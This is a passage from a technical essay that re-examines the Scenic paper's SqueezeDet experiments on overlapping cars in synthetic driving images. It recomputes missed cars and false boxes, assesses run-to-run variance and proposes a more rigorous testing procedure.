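An outside dataset has an advantage, though, because a group that builds its own baseline might build a weak one, and almost any change would then look like an improvement. Fremont and colleagues used the random-driving images for their main experiment because the images were known to be effective for training and because they had not designed them themselves. The two-car baseline does not look weak, at least on images of the same kind, where the detector found 95.7% of the cars.

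### Recall falls while precision barely changes

The table gives all the published scores, in percent. Each is an average over eight training runs, and the ± figure indicates the spread.

| Overlap images in training set | Precision, two-car test set | Recall, two-car test set | Precision, overlap test set | Recall, overlap test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |
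| 10% | 95.3 ± 2.1 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 93.9 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 |
| 20% | 96.5 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.4 |
| 30% | 96.5 ± 0.9 | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 96.0 ± 1.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 |

In the first row, a detector trained only on two-car images loses 13.6 points of recall but only 1.9 points of precision when the test images come from the overlap program. Overlap therefore mostly makes the detector miss cars, unlike rain and darkness, which mostly made the generic model return extra boxes.

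The September 2018 manuscript and the conference paper print the same sixteen scores, but only the manuscript states that the network has difficulty with the partly hidden car and that a 20% share of overlap images improves recall on the overlap test set by 8% (7.6 points in the table). The conference paper describes the improvement simply as large. The table captions in both versions use the symbols for the test sets to describe the mixtures, as if test images had gone into training. This is probably a mistake, because the text in both versions says that the mixtures combine the two training sets.

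Fremont (2020), a preprint of the journal article, describes the test in almost the same words as the conference paper and reaches the same conclusion. Some of the group's other scores changed between versions. For example, the generic model's precision and recall on its ordinary test set are 86.1% and 94.5% in the manuscript, but 83.1% and 92.6% in Fremont. It is safer to compare the two-car scores with each other than with scores from the group's other experiments.

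### How many cars the detector missed

Counts show how lopsided the errors are more clearly than percentages do. The counts below are calculated from the published recall values and the 800 cars in each test set, and do not appear in the Scenic paper.

| Overlap images in training set | Cars missed, two-car test set | Cars missed, overlap test set | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34 | 143 | 13.6 points |
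| 10% | 30 | 105 | 9.3 points |
| 20% | 32 | 82 | 6.3 points |
| 30% | 28 | 79 | 6.4 points |

When trained without overlap images, the detector missed about four times as many cars in the overlap test set as in the two-car test set. If it never missed both cars in the same image, it missed a car in 143 of the 400 overlap images, or more than a third.

A missed car may have no box at all or only a badly placed one. Badly placed boxes lower precision, so the precision score limits how many of the 143 missed cars can have had one. The detector found about 657 cars in the overlap test set. If precision is computed over all boxes together, a precision of 94.6% implies about 694 boxes in total, about 37 of them false. Even if each false box was a badly placed box for a different missed car, more than 100 of the 143 missed cars had no box of their own.

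Fremont and colleagues average precision over images, which changes the calculation a little. An average of 94.6% across 400 images means a total loss of 5.4% of 400, or 21.6, where an image with precision 0 counts as a loss of 1. If one car in an image gets a correct box and the other a misplaced one, the precision is 1/2 and the loss is 0.5. If both cars get misplaced boxes, the precision is 0 and the loss is 1, or 0.5 per car. Each missed car with a misplaced box therefore adds at least 0.5 to the total loss, so there can be at most 43 of them. At least 100 missed cars still had no box of their own.

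The group reported the best precision and the best recall from several stages of each training run, and the two may come from different stages. The estimate still holds because recall at the stage with the best precision was no higher than the published figure, so the detector missed at least as many cars there as that figure implies.

"No box of their own" refers to the detector's final output. SqueezeDet may have produced a suitable box but deleted it during non-maximum suppression or given it too low a confidence score to keep. Or it may have drawn one box that includes part of the other car but still fits the nearer car well enough to count as correct. The scores don't show which of these happened.

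### The recall of the farther car

Recall on the overlap test set averages over the nearer car of each pair, which is in full view, and the farther car, which is harder to detect. The published scores don't separate the two, but the miss counts limit how low recall on the farther car could be. If every missed car in both test sets was the farther one of its pair, the detector found 366 of the 400 farther cars in the two-car test set (91%) and 257 of 400 in the overlap test set (64%). The gap in recall for the farther car would then be 27 points, twice the published gap.

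Some of the missed cars were probably nearer ones, such as dark cars at night, in which case the detector found somewhat more of the farther cars than these figures imply. Still, a tester who wants to know how well a detector finds half-hidden cars should report recall for the farther car separately. Scenic makes this easy because every sampled scene includes each car's position, so the tester can identify the farther car by its distance from the camera car.

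The published gap is also diluted because neither test set is pure. The rough estimates for the two programs were that the cars overlap in about 15% of two-car images and in about 93% of overlap images. Let a be the recall on images where the cars overlap and c the recall on images where they do not. If overlap is equally hard in both test sets, the first row of the table gives two equations:

0.15a + 0.85c = 95.7

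0.93a + 0.07c = 82.1

The solution is a ≈ 81 and c ≈ 98, a gap of about 17 points. The estimate of 15% is crude, and overlaps in the two-car images may be milder or more severe than those in the overlap images. Still, comparing overlapping pairs with cleanly separated pairs would probably show an effect larger than 13.6 points.

### What else differs between the two sets

Moving the second car can change more than the overlap. The obvious concern is distance, because the overlap program always places one car 4 to 10 metres behind the other, and distant cars look smaller.

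Rough calculations, however, give almost the same average distances for the two sets. If the camera looks out over open ground and cars can stand anywhere in the 80-degree, 30-metre field of view, two cars placed independently are on average about 16 and 24 metres from the camera. For the overlap program, the averages are about 17 and 24 metres after Scenic has discarded the scenes in which the farther car is out of view. On a narrow, straight road, the averages are about 13 and 22 metres for the two-car program and 15 and 22 metres for the overlap program.

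The distances differ more at the extremes. In the open-ground calculation, about one in six of the farther cars in the overlap set has its centre beyond 30 metres, with only its near end inside the field of view. The two-car program never places a car's centre that far away, so a detector trained only on two-car images has no training examples of such cars. This may cause some of the extra misses.

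The visible size of the farther car is harder to separate from overlap, because hiding part of a car leaves fewer pixels to recognize it by. In the flat-car model, with the farther car 26 metres away, a sideways offset of 1.5 metres hides 40% of it. The remaining 60% fills as many pixels as an entire car would at 34 metres. At 1.25 metres, the smallest offset, the visible part fills as many pixels as an entire car at about 38 metres. No car in the two-car training set is that small in the picture. So the experiment cannot separate failures caused by another car being in the way from failures caused by too little of the car showing.

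Two further test sets would help, neither of which is in the Scenic paper. One keeps the two cars close together at the same distances but moves the farther one out from behind the nearer one. This takes a single changed line in the overlap program:

```
side = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (3.5, 5)
```

With an offset of at least 3.5 metres, ordinary cars overlap in the image only if the nearer one is within about 12 metres of the camera. If recall on this set stayed near 95%, neither distance nor the presence of a nearby car could explain the drop to 82.1%. The control is imperfect because the farther car now often needs a second lane, so Scenic would discard more scenes on narrow roads and the mix of roads would shift.

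The other test set would show cars in full view that are as small as the visible part of a half-hidden one. Here the camera car needs a longer range of view, because the default stops at 30 metres:

```
ego = EgoCar with visibleDistance 60
Car offset by (-5, 5) @ (34, 38)
```

Low recall on these images would suggest that the number of visible pixels accounts for much of the problem. High recall would point to the overlap itself, such as the odd shape of a car with one side missing or the way the detector handles two boxes close together.

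### What the mixtures show about scarce training data

The two-car training images include few partly hidden cars, which could be why the detector misses them. The mixtures test this explanation by adding more examples. Replacing 100 of the 1,000 training images with overlap images recovered about 38 of the missed cars, and replacing another 100 recovered about 22 more. Recall on the two-car test set stayed between 95.7% and 96.5%, even when 300 of the two-car training images had been replaced. This stability is not very surprising, since every overlap image also contains a nearer car in plain view.

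With overlap images making up 30% of the training set, the detector found 64 more cars in the overlap test set than it did when trained without them, with no increase in false boxes. Precision rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, so the higher recall did not come from returning more wrong boxes. The training set stayed the same size, so the gain must come from the content of the images. The scarcity of overlap examples in training is therefore part of the reason the detector misses cars.

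It is less certain how scarce overlapping cars were in the unmixed training set. If cars overlap in 15% of two-car images, that set already had about 150 images with some overlap, and the 30% mixture had about 385 by the same rough estimates. The number of overlapping pairs would then have less than tripled, while missed cars fell by almost half. The kind of overlap may matter as much as the number of images. The two-car program produces pairs that barely touch and pairs in which one car completely hides the other, and neither teaches the detector much about a car that is one-third hidden.

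More examples did not close the gap. At a 30% share of overlap images, the detector still missed about 51 more cars in the overlap test set than in the two-car test set, and the gap in recall was 6.4 points, or 47% of the original 13.6. With the last 100 overlap images, the detector found only about 3 more cars, well within the spread between runs.

The detector may have learned most of what it could from such images. Some of the remaining cars may be too hidden to detect. By the earlier estimate, about 28 cars in the overlap test set have more than half of their width hidden. Even if all 28 were impossible to detect, they would explain only about half of the remaining 51. Non-maximum suppression could account for others, because it follows a fixed rule that training does not change.

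The flattening could also be temporary, since 300 images is a small training set for a neural network and results vary enough between runs to hide a slow improvement. The group had generated 1,000 overlap images, but the published table stops at a 30% share. Training on all 1,000 would show how much SqueezeDet can gain from a set of this size. If recall on the overlap test set stayed near 90%, replacing more two-car images with overlap images would not help much, and the next step would be to change the detector or try a much larger training set. If recall rose to about 95%, the shortage of overlap images in training would explain nearly the whole gap.

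The extra training images also come from the same program as the overlap test images, with the same ranges for the farther car's position and heading. The detector may have become better at this particular arrangement without improving as much on a car behind a lorry or a car crossing the road behind another. Testing for this requires an overlap program that the detector has not trained on. In the published program, the farther car's statement could become

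```
Car beyond near by side @ (4, 10), apparently facing 90 deg
```

which turns the farther car side-on to the camera. The detector trained on the 30% mixture and the one trained only on two-car images could then take the same new test. If the first still missed far fewer cars, it would have learned something about partly hidden cars in general.

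## Testing a detector trained on random-driving images

In the two-car experiment, Scenic generated both the training and the test images. In their main experiment, Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on another group's random-driving images and tested it on overlap images. Precision was lower on the overlap images than on new random-driving images, but recall was much higher.

### The random-driving images

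Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues report in *Driving in the Matrix* (2016), the preprint of their 2017 study, capturing one image per second, with up to five versions of the same moment in different weather. They built sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 images.

They used the game's stencil and depth values to draw a tight box around each vehicle. Depth separates vehicles that overlap in the image because the distance jumps where one ends and the other begins. These boxes should cover only the visible part of a half-hidden car. They also labeled cars that were too far away for the game's physics engine to handle.

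Fremont and colleagues chose this proven dataset partly because they had not designed it, which they thought would make any improvement from Scenic more striking. The dataset is better suited to testing whether Scenic images can improve a strong training set than to testing how overlap affects a detector.

### The design and the scores

The group selected 5,000 random-driving images for training and 200 for testing, and took another 250 training images and 200 test images from the overlap program. They trained SqueezeDet on the 5,000 random-driving images, then trained it again after replacing 250 of them (5%) with the overlap training images. Each run lasted 5,000 steps of 20 images, or about 20 passes through the training set.

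Near the end of each run, the group saved ten versions of the network, 10 steps apart, and kept the one with the highest sum of precision and recall. Each run's precision and recall therefore come from the same network, which was not always true in the two-car experiment. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percent.

| Test set | Score | Random-driving images only | 5% overlap images |
|---|---|---|---|
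| Random-driving | Precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Random-driving | Recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Random-driving | AP | 36.1 ± 1.1 | 36.0 ± 1.0 |
| Overlap | Precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlap | Recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Overlap | AP | 61.7 ± 2.2 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |

In the 2020 preprint of the journal article, Fremont and colleagues repeat these scores unchanged.

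Before any replacement, precision was 10.1 points lower on the overlap images than on the other test set, but recall was 28.6 points higher and AP was 25.6 points higher. In the overview of the Scenic paper, Fremont and colleagues write that this detector performs significantly worse on overlapping cars, but only the precision score supports that. They also note that the experiment's results hold under AP. This is true of the improvement after the replacement, but not of the worse performance on overlapping cars.

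### Why recall is higher on the overlap images

Fremont and colleagues presume that the reversal comes from the number of cars, which is always two in an overlap image.

The number of cars differs a lot between the two test sets. According to *Multilevel Knowledge Transfer for Cross-Domain Object Detection* (2021), the 10,000-image version of the dataset has 57,776 labelled cars, or about 5.8 per image. The Scenic paper does not specify which version was used. If the 200 random-driving test images were typical of the 10,000-image version, they contained about 1,156 cars, and the detector, with a recall of 37.1%, found about 429 of them, or 2.1 per image. On the overlap set it found 263 of 400 cars, or 1.3 per image.

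The detector therefore found more cars in an average random-driving image than an overlap image contains, so it did not stop after one or two. SqueezeDet keeps up to 64 boxes per image, enough for ordinary traffic. The generic model, trained on Scenic images of one to four cars, also had a recall of 92.6% on new images of that kind. A few extra cars do not seem to hurt detection much when they are all close to the camera.

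Distance is a more likely cause. In Scenic's game library, a car must be at least partly within the 30-metre field of view, while the random-driving images include labels for cars beyond the range of the physics engine. If both sets of images have the same shape and an 80-degree view, a car 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, 100 metres away, would be roughly 15 pixels wide and 5 or 6 pixels high after resizing, smaller than the 17-pixel spacing of SqueezeDet's grid points. If the detector found only the two nearest cars in every image, its recall at 5.8 cars per image would be about 35%, close to the published 37.1%.

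The random-driving test set also contains overlap, since cars in dense traffic hide one another. Fremont and colleagues state that the training images include many overlapping cars. The random-driving test images therefore mix near, distant and hidden cars, while every image in the other set shows one pair of cars fairly close to the camera.

The group's split of the dataset into training and test images probably did not lower recall. Images captured one second apart show nearly the same traffic, and images of the same moment in different weather show exactly the same traffic. The group selected images at random and does not mention keeping near-duplicates in the same set, so some test images may closely resemble training images. This would make the random-driving test set easier.

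A tester could check the paper's explanation without new training by grouping the labelled cars by box height and computing recall for each group. If recall on the larger cars were about the same in images with two cars and in images with ten, distance would be the main cause. If it fell steadily as the number of cars grew, the paper's explanation would be better supported.

### Why precision is lower on the overlap images

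Fremont and colleagues conclude from the drop in precision that the network predicts lower-quality boxes for overlapping cars. This conclusion is less certain when the scores are converted to numbers of boxes. The Scenic paper does not report the counts below, which are calculated from its published averages. The random-driving rows also assume 5.8 cars per image.

| Training images | Test set | Cars | Found | Missed | False boxes |
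|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-driving only | Random-driving | 1,156 | 429 | 727 | 159 |
| Random-driving only | Overlap | 400 | 263 | 137 | 156 |
| 5% overlap | Random-driving | 1,156 | 428 | 728 | 157 |
| 5% overlap | Overlap | 400 | 269 | 131 | 122 |

The counts of false boxes are approximate because they pool all the boxes in a test set, while the group averages precision over images.

Before the replacement, the detector returned about as many false boxes on 200 overlap images as on 200 random-driving images, so precision could be lower on the overlap set just because there were fewer cars to find. With 156 false boxes, precision would be 73% for 429 correct boxes but is 63% for 263.

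The published scores don't show whether overlap causes the false boxes, because that depends on where the boxes are. If most of them are on road signs, shadows or buildings, the number per image should be about the same in both sets, regardless of overlap. If most are on or near cars, the detector does much worse on the overlap images, with 0.39 false boxes per car compared with 0.14 on the random-driving images.

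They also don't show how many missed cars had a badly placed box. There were 137 missed cars and about 156 false boxes, so every missed car could have had a badly placed box, leaving about 19 surplus boxes. The detector could also have drawn nothing near the missed cars, which would make all of the roughly 156 boxes surplus. In the two-car experiment, by contrast, most of the missed cars cannot have had a badly placed box.

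Some of the false boxes may come from a labelling mismatch. If the overlap labels cover whole cars, but the detector learned from the random-driving images to outline only the visible parts, then by the earlier estimate of 7%, about 14 of the 200 farther cars would each add a false box and a missed car. Small placement errors would add more, but probably not enough to explain most of the 156 false boxes.

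### What the 250 overlap images changed

After the replacement, precision on the overlap set rose by 6.1 points and recall by 1.6. The detector returned about 34 fewer false boxes but missed only about 6 fewer cars. These figures are averages over runs that varied widely, especially in precision.

When a badly placed box moves to the right position, the number of false boxes and the number of missed cars both fall by one. But about 28 of the 34 false boxes disappeared without any net gain in cars found, so the overlap images probably did not mainly teach the detector to place its boxes better. Some of those 28 may have been badly placed boxes that the detector stopped drawing, and others may have been second boxes on cars it had already found.

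If the group calculated AP from the same boxes as the other scores, most of the false boxes on the overlap set before the replacement must have had low confidence. AP could then be no higher than recall, because the curve behind it ends at the highest recall that the detector reaches. Recall was 65.7, and the AP of 61.7 was close to this limit. If the false boxes had been spread evenly through the confidence ranking, AP would have been only about 41, the product of recall and precision (0.657 × 0.628).

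For example, the numbers fit if 195 of the 263 correct boxes ranked above every false box and the other 68 were mixed evenly with the 156 false ones. Dropping the lower-ranked half of the mixed boxes would then raise precision from 63% to 75% and lower recall from 66% to 57%. The precision score therefore depends heavily on the confidence cut-off, which Fremont and colleagues do not report.

After the replacement, AP rose by 4.1 points, from 61.7 to 65.8, while its limit rose by only 1.6. The rest of the gain must come from fewer false boxes ranking above correct ones. So the overlap images did more than remove boxes from the bottom of the list, where a higher cut-off would have removed them too.

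Scores on the random-driving test set hardly changed. Precision went from 72.9% to 73.1%, recall from 37.1% to 37.0%, and AP from 36.1 to 36.0. Replacing 250 of the 5,000 random-driving training images therefore did not noticeably lower these scores. Fremont and colleagues stress this result because they wanted to improve the detector on a hard case without making it worse on ordinary images.

### The missing control

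The overlap images differ from the random-driving images in more than the arrangement of the cars. They come from Scenic's own library, with 13 car models, a fixed camera car and possibly different labelling rules. A detector that has never seen a Scenic image may return extra boxes on any of them, including those without overlapping cars.

The two-car test set could separate these causes, but the Scenic paper gives no score on it for the detector trained on random-driving images. Precision well above 63% there would make overlap the likely cause of the drop, since the overlapping-car set also has two cars per image and comes from the same library. If precision were about 63% on both sets, overlap would not explain the drop.

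The improvement after the replacement needs a similar check, because the 250 new images showed overlapping cars and were also the first Scenic images the detector was trained on. To separate the two effects, a tester could replace 250 random-driving images with two-car Scenic images and measure precision on the overlap set again. Any gain would mostly come from training on Scenic images, because relatively few of the two-car images show overlapping cars. The rest of the published gain could be attributed to the overlapping cars.

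### How to describe the failure

A tester can learn more about the false boxes by checking which labelled car each one overlaps most. This requires only the saved boxes and labels, without retraining the detector.

| Position of the false box | Kind of error | What a correction would change |
|---|---|---|
| On a car that no other box matches, with too low an IoU | Badly placed box | One false box fewer and one missed car fewer |
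| On a car that another box already matches | Duplicate | One false box fewer |
| On no car at all | Background error | One false box fewer |

Lowering the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 is a quicker but rougher test. Many badly placed boxes would then count as correct detections, so precision and recall would both rise. Duplicates and background errors would still count as false positives.

Until someone makes such a check, we can say only that SqueezeDet, after training on random-driving images, returned many badly placed or surplus boxes on overlap images, about 156 in 200 images, or 0.78 per image. In the two-car experiment, the detector trained without overlap images returned about 0.09 per image.

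The detector trained on random-driving images also missed about a third of the cars in the overlap set, but it missed nearly two thirds of the cars in ordinary traffic. "SqueezeDet misses overlapping cars" is therefore a misleading summary of its results, though a fair one of the two-car experiment. Adding overlap images to the training set mainly removed false boxes in the random-driving experiment, whereas in the two-car experiment it mainly recovered missed cars.

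A driving system that uses the detector could drive into a car the detector misses, or brake unnecessarily for a false box. A test report should therefore count missed cars and false boxes separately, and name the training set, the test set and the confidence cut-off. For this detector, the entry could read: "Trained on 5,000 random-driving images and tested on 200 overlap images: 137 of 400 cars missed, about 156 false boxes, cut-off not reported."

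## Checking the result over repeated training runs

Fremont and colleagues trained each version of the detector eight times and published the averages, because training a neural network involves chance. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of randomness: the network's starting values, the order in which it sees the images, and the random changes the training program makes to them. Two runs of the same recipe therefore give different detectors, so a difference in results between two training sets means little unless it is large compared with the difference between runs.

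### What changed from run to run

In the two-car experiment, the training images also varied randomly between runs. For a 10% share of overlap images, Fremont and colleagues drew a new random 900 of the 1,000 two-car images and 100 of the 1,000 overlap images for each run. Any two of these runs have about 820 of their 1,000 images in common, compared with about 580 at a 30% share.

At a 0% share, every run uses all 1,000 two-car images, so the ± of 1.4 points on that detector's overlap recall must come from the training alone. The mixtures have ± figures of 1.4 to 1.8 for the same score, so the choice of images seems to add little variation, though eight runs are too few to be sure. If the 1.4 is a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single run from the average) and the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.8.

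The training sets varied less in the random-driving experiment. Every run with replacements used the same 250 overlap images and differed only in which random-driving images they replaced, so two runs shared about 95% of their images. A different 250 images from the same Scenic program might have helped the detector more or less, and the ± figures don't include that variation. The training set without replacements was again the same in every run, unless the group redrew the 5,000 images each time. The paper's text describes one selection of 5,000, but a table caption mentions random selections.

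All eight runs used the same test images, so they show how much a score depends on training but not how much it depends on the particular scenes in the test set.

### Choosing among saved networks

A detector's scores go up and down even near the end of training, so the group saved several versions of each network and reported the best scores. In the two-car experiment, they took the highest precision and the highest recall separately from the versions saved at 4,000, 4,250, 4,500, 4,750 and 5,000 steps. If a run had 96% precision and 80% recall at step 4,250, and 93% precision and 84% recall at step 4,750, it would go into the average as 96% and 84%, although no version achieved both.

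The random-driving experiment avoided this by keeping only the network with the highest sum of precision and recall among the last ten. The September 2018 manuscript used a looser rule, taking the best precision and the best recall among the last 50 saved networks. In that manuscript, Fremont and colleagues claimed that the overlap images made the detector significantly better on the random-driving test set. In the conference paper, the scores on that set stay the same. The stricter rule may explain the difference, but the group may also have rerun the experiment.

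The group does not state which images it used to compare the saved networks. Fremont repeats the random-driving scores in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Improvisation* (2019), but does not say there either. If the group used the test images rather than a separate set, the published scores are somewhat too high, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

The size of the overestimate depends on how much the scores vary between saved networks, which the group does not report. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. If recall had a standard deviation of 1 point between saved networks, the two-car rule, which picks from five, would add about 1.2 points. The random-driving rule picks from ten, but it may add less than 1.54 standard deviations because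 networks 10 steps apart have had almost the same training.

Most of this bonus cancels when both sides of a comparison receive it, unless one score is noisier than the other. In the two-car experiment, recall varied more between runs on the overlap test set than on the two-car test set (1.4 against 0.5 points). If it also varied more between saved networks, the rule raised the overlap recall more, and the true gap is a little wider than 13.6 points. In the random-driving experiment, precision on the overlap images was noisiest before the replacement, so the bonus would have raised the starting score most and hidden part of the gain. Choosing saved networks on the test images would therefore make the individual scores less reliable, but it probably did not create either effect.

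### Two readings of the ± figures

The Scenic papers and the thesis do not define the ±. It could be the standard deviation of the eight runs or the standard error, which is the uncertainty of their average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so if the ± is a standard deviation, the uncertainty of each average is the ± divided by √8, or only about a third of the ±.

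The calculations that follow are arithmetic on the published scores and do not appear in the Scenic papers. For two independent averages, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. For the 13.6-point gap in recall, the harsher reading takes the ± figures as standard errors and gives

√(0.5² + 1.4²) = 1.49 points

and the gap is 13.6 / 1.49, or about 9 standard errors. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error shrinks to 1.49 / 2.83 = 0.53, and the gap is about 26 standard errors. The formula is not quite right here, since the same eight networks took both tests. But even if their errors always pushed the two scores in opposite directions, the standard error would be at most 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 points, and the gap would still be 7 standard errors. Chance in training does not explain it.

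With this many runs, a difference usually has to be a little over 2 standard errors to count as statistically significant. The table shows the same calculation for the other main comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard errors if ± is a standard deviation | Standard errors if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-car experiment, overlap recall, 0% to 10% overlap images | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
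| Two-car experiment, overlap recall, 0% to 20% | 7.6 | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| Two-car experiment, overlap recall, 20% to 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Random-driving experiment, overlap precision, 0% to 5% | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Random-driving experiment, overlap AP, 0% to 5% | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Random-driving experiment, overlap recall, 0% to 5% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The gain from a 20% share of overlap images in the two-car experiment is unlikely to be noise, whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors. In the random-driving experiment, the evidence for a gain in precision depends on which they are. If they are standard deviations, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. If they are standard errors, that rises to about 40%, and the result is not evidence of a gain in precision. The evidence for a gain in AP is stronger, but the gain in recall could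 be noise in either case.

The ±6.1 on the overlap precision is more likely a standard deviation than a standard error. If it were a standard error, single runs would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and roughly a third of them would fall below 46% or above 80%. Spreads this large do occur when detectors are adapted to small datasets. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports standard deviations over three runs that averaged 28% of the mean score. On a dataset of lacrosse images, the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. A standard deviation of 17 points on a mean of 62.8 would be about as large relative to the mean, but the Berkeley detector had 5,000 training images, so its scores would probably vary less.

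The spread between training runs is very small with large training sets. On COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, the four detectors in *Order Matters* (2026) had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 AP points over three runs. *NIF* (2026) reports at most 0.105 points over four runs on the aerial images of the DOTA benchmark. Averaging over many datasets also reduces the spread. The detectors in *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), trained ten times on each of 100 datasets, varied much more on a single dataset than in their overall average. The larger, single-dataset spread is the relevant one for the Berkeley scores because each comes from one test set.

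How the ± figures are read also affects the claim that training on overlap images does not reduce performance on ordinary images. Recall on the random-driving test set fell by only 0.1 points, but if the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2.1 to +1.9 points. For AP, it is about 1.1 points either way. A small loss is therefore possible, and on the harsher reading the interval for recall is nearly three times as wide. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) addresses the same problem in image recognition. Two versions of a system differed by 0.1 points over three paired runs, with an interval from −0.6 to +0.8, and the paper does not treat this as evidence of equal performance.

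### The error from a fixed test set

A different set of 400 overlap scenes would have given a different recall, even for the same eight networks. If the 800 cars are independent and each has an 82.1% chance of detection, the standard error of recall is

√(0.821 × 0.179 / 800) = 0.0136, or 1.4 points

This is about as large as the error from training on the more pessimistic reading of the ±. On the two-car test set, the same formula gives 0.7 points. The two cars in an image are not fully independent, since they share the weather, light and road. If the detector always found both or missed both, the standard error on the overlap set would rise to 1.9 points. Averaging over eight networks, however, reduces the variation, because a car on which the networks disagree gets an average result between found and missed.

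Adding the sampling errors for both test sets to the harsher training error gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for the gap in recall:

√(1.49² + 1.36² + 0.72²) = 2.1

The gap is then still more than 6 standard errors.

The random-driving experiment has a smaller margin for error. Its overlap test set has 400 cars, and precision is calculated from about 400 predicted boxes, so each precision score has a sampling error of about 2.4 points. Some of this error cancels because the test set was the same before and after the replacement, and a hard scene is hard both times. Without the results for each image, we can't tell how much cancels. If none did, the 6.1-point gain would fall from 2.5 to about 1.5 standard errors, even with the ± read as a standard deviation. In that case, the gain would be plausible for new scenes but not established.

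Repeated training cannot reduce the error that comes from the choice of test images. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, treats the choice of test items as the dominant source of uncertainty in benchmark scores. Behbahani and colleagues, who used a test set of 31 photographs, note that their intervals show how stable a ranking is across training runs, but not whether it would hold with other photographs.

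### A procedure for a new test

To check whether a 20% share of overlap images still reduces missed cars with another detector or in another simulator, a tester first samples three separate batches of scenes from each of the two programs. One batch is for training, one for choosing among saved networks and one for testing. Scenic draws every scene independently, so the batches share only the program. If the images come from drives through the game instead, each drive should go entirely into one batch so that near-copies stay together.

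Data leaks easily between batches. Behbahani and colleagues tested whether synthetic images improve a detector for waste held up to a campus bin, and pasted cut-out hands into some of their training images. Two of the hands came from test photographs, so the team discarded the experiment, rebuilt the images with hands from the training photographs and repeated all four runs. The corrected gain in average precision was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.199, too wide to show a reliable effect.

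The test batch should be large, since test images need no training time. Quadrupling the Berkeley overlap set to 1,600 images would halve the sampling error of recall to about 0.7 points. Recall for the farther car alone has a larger error because it is measured on half as many cars. At a recall near 64%, its standard error is 2.4 points with 400 images and 1.2 points with 1,600.

For each training run, the tester draws new images for both detectors. Run 1 might train the baseline on 1,000 new two-car images and the mixture detector on the same set with 200 images replaced by new overlap images. Run 2 would repeat this with another 1,000 two-car images. The spread between runs then reflects the choice of images for both detectors, which it did not in the Berkeley experiments. This takes eight times as many images, so a simulator that needs no hand filtering helps a lot.

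The tester then uses one written rule to choose a saved network, looking only at the selection batch, and scores that network once on the test batch. Behbahani and colleagues worked this way with 31 validation photographs. The tester can instead always take the last network, which adds some noise but no bias.

Each run now yields a pair of scores, and the tester should analyse the differences within pairs. Suppose eight pairs give gains in recall of 3.9, 5.6, 4.1, 6.0, 2.8, 5.2, 4.7 and 6.1 points. The mean gain is 4.8, the standard deviation is 1.15 and the standard error is 1.15 / √8 = 0.41. For eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 3.8 to 5.8 points. This interval accounts for variation from training and from the choice of training images. To account for variation from the choice of test images, the tester can use a bootstrap, drawing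 images from the test batch at random with replacement, recomputing the gain, and repeating this a thousand times or more. The tester should draw whole images instead of single cars, because the two cars in a scene share its conditions.

Pairing helps most on the test images, because both detectors are tested on the same cars. In the Berkeley two-car experiment, the detector trained on the 30% mixture found 64 more cars than the baseline, a gain of 8 points of recall. If it found 74 cars that the baseline missed and missed 10 that the baseline found, the sampling error of the gain would be 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 if the two scores were treated as coming from different test sets. Giving both detectors the same random seed helps less, because different training sets lead to different training steps anyway.

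The number of runs should be fixed before the first result, because stopping early can understate the variation between runs. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), the standard deviation of one score of a small detector was 0.003 over the first three runs and 0.0245 over all five. Four pairs of runs are also few for a test. If all four favour the same training set, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, gives a p-value of 0.125, compared with 0.008 for eight pairs that agree.

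To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two unpaired averages, a tester needs about 15.7 × s² / d² runs for each training set, where s is the standard deviation of single runs. With s at 1.6 points, as for overlap recall in the two-car experiment, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 40 runs. Eight runs are therefore too few to show whether recall levels off between the 20% and the 30% mixture. For the precision gain in the random-driving experiment, the formula gives 10 runs if the ± is a standard deviation and 80 if it is a standard error. Small gains from synthetic images often need this kind of check. In *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026), some gains for pretrained detectors had confidence intervals that included zero after three runs.

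A tester who cannot estimate the spread of the results in advance can train eight pairs, then add four at a time, up to 24, until the 95% interval extends less than 1 point either way. The decision to stop must not depend on whether the result looks favourable. Someone who tests for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of announcing an effect that doesn't exist.

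Finally, the tester should publish the score of every run. *NIF* does this for its four runs, identifies its measure of spread as the standard deviation, and gives the divisor in the formula. A table of the eight pairs of scores would let readers compute whichever measure of spread they need.

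## Why a one-pass detector can lose one of two overlapping cars

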